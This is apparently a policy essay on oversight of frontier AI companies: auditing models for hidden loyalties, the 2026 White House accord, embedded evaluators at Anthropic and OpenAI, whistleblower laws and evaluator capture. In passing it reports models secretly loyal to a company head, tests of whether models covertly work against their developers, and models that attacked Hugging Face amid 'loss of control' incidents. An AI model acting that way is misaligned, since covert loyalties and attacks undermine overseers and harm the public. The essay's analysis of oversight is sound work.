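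A model can't always recognise misuse from a single request. Lobbying is legal, and looking for a flaw in software is also the first step towards fixing it. Forethought therefore wants companies to log how people use their models and review the logs for patterns across many sessions.

Auditors looking for hidden loyalties in a model would ideally see its training code and the history of changes to that code, as well as its internals and training data, because some ways of inserting a loyalty are much easier to spot in the code and its history. If a company won't give outsiders that much access, Forethought suggests giving full access to an internal team and less to the outsiders. This arrangement is weakest when the suspect is the chief executive, because the internal team works for him.

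How widely to share an AI capability depends on what it can do. Forethought proposes sharing strategic planning widely, and giving hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems. Employees and auditors would have the company's best AI for AI research, so that an executive couldn't use it to build a hidden loyalty into a model that was too sophisticated for them to find. Few people would have access to military capabilities, and several government bodies would oversee their use.

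Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but argues that some would be hard for the leader to remove alone and that the others could still deter opportunists. This is less reassuring when a founder holds most of the votes, because the founder could lawfully dismiss the auditors, restrict access and change the model spec long before doing anything illegal.

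### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company promised to:

- monitor its models during training and use, particularly for hacking and for biological and chemical threats
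- have an internal team check that these controls work
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them
- give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all this and making sure that the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, although *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". In June Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine frontier models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the accord went in the other direction, towards what Trump called "self-policing" (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026).

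It also leaves most of the details to the companies. It establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company head could therefore hire a lenient auditor and give it little to examine. None of the four promises requires the company to publish the auditor's findings.

The board committee would help most at a company where the chief executive can't choose the directors. At SpaceX, a committee could oppose Musk only as long as he allowed it. Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI already had board committees on risk or safety, so this promise may change little for them.

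The signatories did accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump has since created a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to report on AI's risks and opportunities by about the start of February 2027.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Outside testers often see a model only shortly before its release. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, embedded evaluators could observe training, speak with staff and examine the decisions behind a model's behaviour.

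Anthropic had already let outsiders criticise its work. In May METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey about the use of Anthropic's model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and how its questions were divided up.

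On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

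These terms followed hard bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic directly pays the consulting company Accenture for its work as an evaluator. The two companies already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own statement that evaluators should be independent of the company they evaluate. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer.

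### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. It chose the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choices but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Its terms are much narrower than those METR has at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limits |
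|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to publish what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Six weeks; selected models and tests |
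| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they can see more. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public would have learned nothing from a report written under these terms about the models that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them.

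Transluce will, however, give its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, and can take disputes about access directly to the committee. This may be the most useful part of the arrangement, because it gives the committee, which has no known staff of its own, information that OpenAI's managers haven't edited.

An employee who wants to warn an evaluator about the chief executive has a harder time. If employees who aren't on an approved list approach the evaluator Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also complained that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry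 has no standards yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

Mowshowitz adds that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. None of them is looking specifically for loyalty to one person, either. Apollo will test whether models could work against their developers' intentions, but a model secretly loyal to the head of the company would be doing what its most powerful developer intended.

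Evaluators also have too little time and too few people. Those who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. More staff wouldn't solve everything, because the science is immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure test results reveal much beyond the test's specific settings.

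A company head could let these pilots expire, refuse further access or move sensitive work into a project outside their scope. The evaluators' best defence is publicity. Transluce has promised to report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so the public would at least learn of a refusal. That would matter more at OpenAI or Anthropic, where someone other than the company's head can replace most of the directors, than at a company whose head also controls the board. Neither pledge covers Musk's or Zuckerberg's company.

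### Audits and whistleblowing under the law

A company head can't cancel a legal duty. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. A reluctant company could still look for a friendly auditor, disclose only what the law demands and lobby for repeal. A yearly audit would also be more likely to explain an accident like the Hugging Face attack than to prevent it, because that attack unfolded within weeks.

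Employees can raise the alarm much sooner if they don't fear for their jobs. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has prohibited developers from punishing employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or the problem.

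Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. This exception helps when the accused is a dominant chief executive, although the directors who receive the report may owe their seats to him.

The act defines a catastrophic risk mainly by the scale of deaths, injuries and financial damage, so an order to make a model secretly loyal to the chief executive might not count unless it threatened harm on that scale. The act also doesn't list outside evaluators among the people employees may safely report to.

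The second gap became important when OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers in autumn 2026. Two of them, Balesni and Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, that fear would make embedded evaluators less effective.

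A company head who replaces employees with AI will have fewer potential whistleblowers. Forethought suggests that AI systems could partly replace those whistleblowers by alerting independent outsiders when someone asks them for help with a coup. But whoever controls the systems' training could remove that behaviour, so outsiders would have to check regularly that it still worked.

Public authorities don't need a company's permission to investigate. In November California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had negotiated the terms of OpenAI's restructuring, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the whole industry. A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents that no evaluator's contract covers, but it usually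 starts after the harm has happened.

### When the outsiders are captured

The main objection to all these checks is that outsiders can be captured too, either by the companies or by a government that wants the power for itself.

Companies can influence evaluators by choosing and sometimes paying them. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests money isn't Goodfire's main motive. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators lack a viable business model.

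Some of these problems can be fixed. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Using several evaluators also helps if they examine the same question. OpenAI's evaluators mostly examine different questions, so a single compromised evaluator could leave a subject unchecked.

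Capture by a government is more dangerous. An official who can delay a release for safety reasons could also use that power to punish a company for criticising the president, or to demand a model that obeys him. For this reason, Forethought opposes merging frontier developers into a single national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

It proposes dividing the outside power as well. Both the executive and the legislature, including members of all major parties, would receive information about the most capable models. Armed forces would buy AI from several developers, and no single person could command enough military AI to stage a coup. Contracts would let both the government and the company veto especially dangerous projects.

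Forethought also argues that a government can't change a developer's terms of service by itself. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic partly supports this. Anthropic kept its restrictions, but the Pentagon could still sign deals with Google and OpenAI. A developer's terms can stop a government from misusing that developer's AI, but they don't protect the public if a competitor will accept weaker terms.

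Evaluators who can only inspect and publish are less worth capturing than a regulator who can stop a training run, but they are easier for a company head to ignore. Any authority strong enough to stop someone like Musk would be dangerous in the wrong hands, which is a reason to divide the job among several bodies. State laws help divide it, even if each one's requirements are modest. A company head who wins over the White House still has to deal with California's attorney general and, from 2028, Illinois's auditing rules, unless Congress overrides the state laws.
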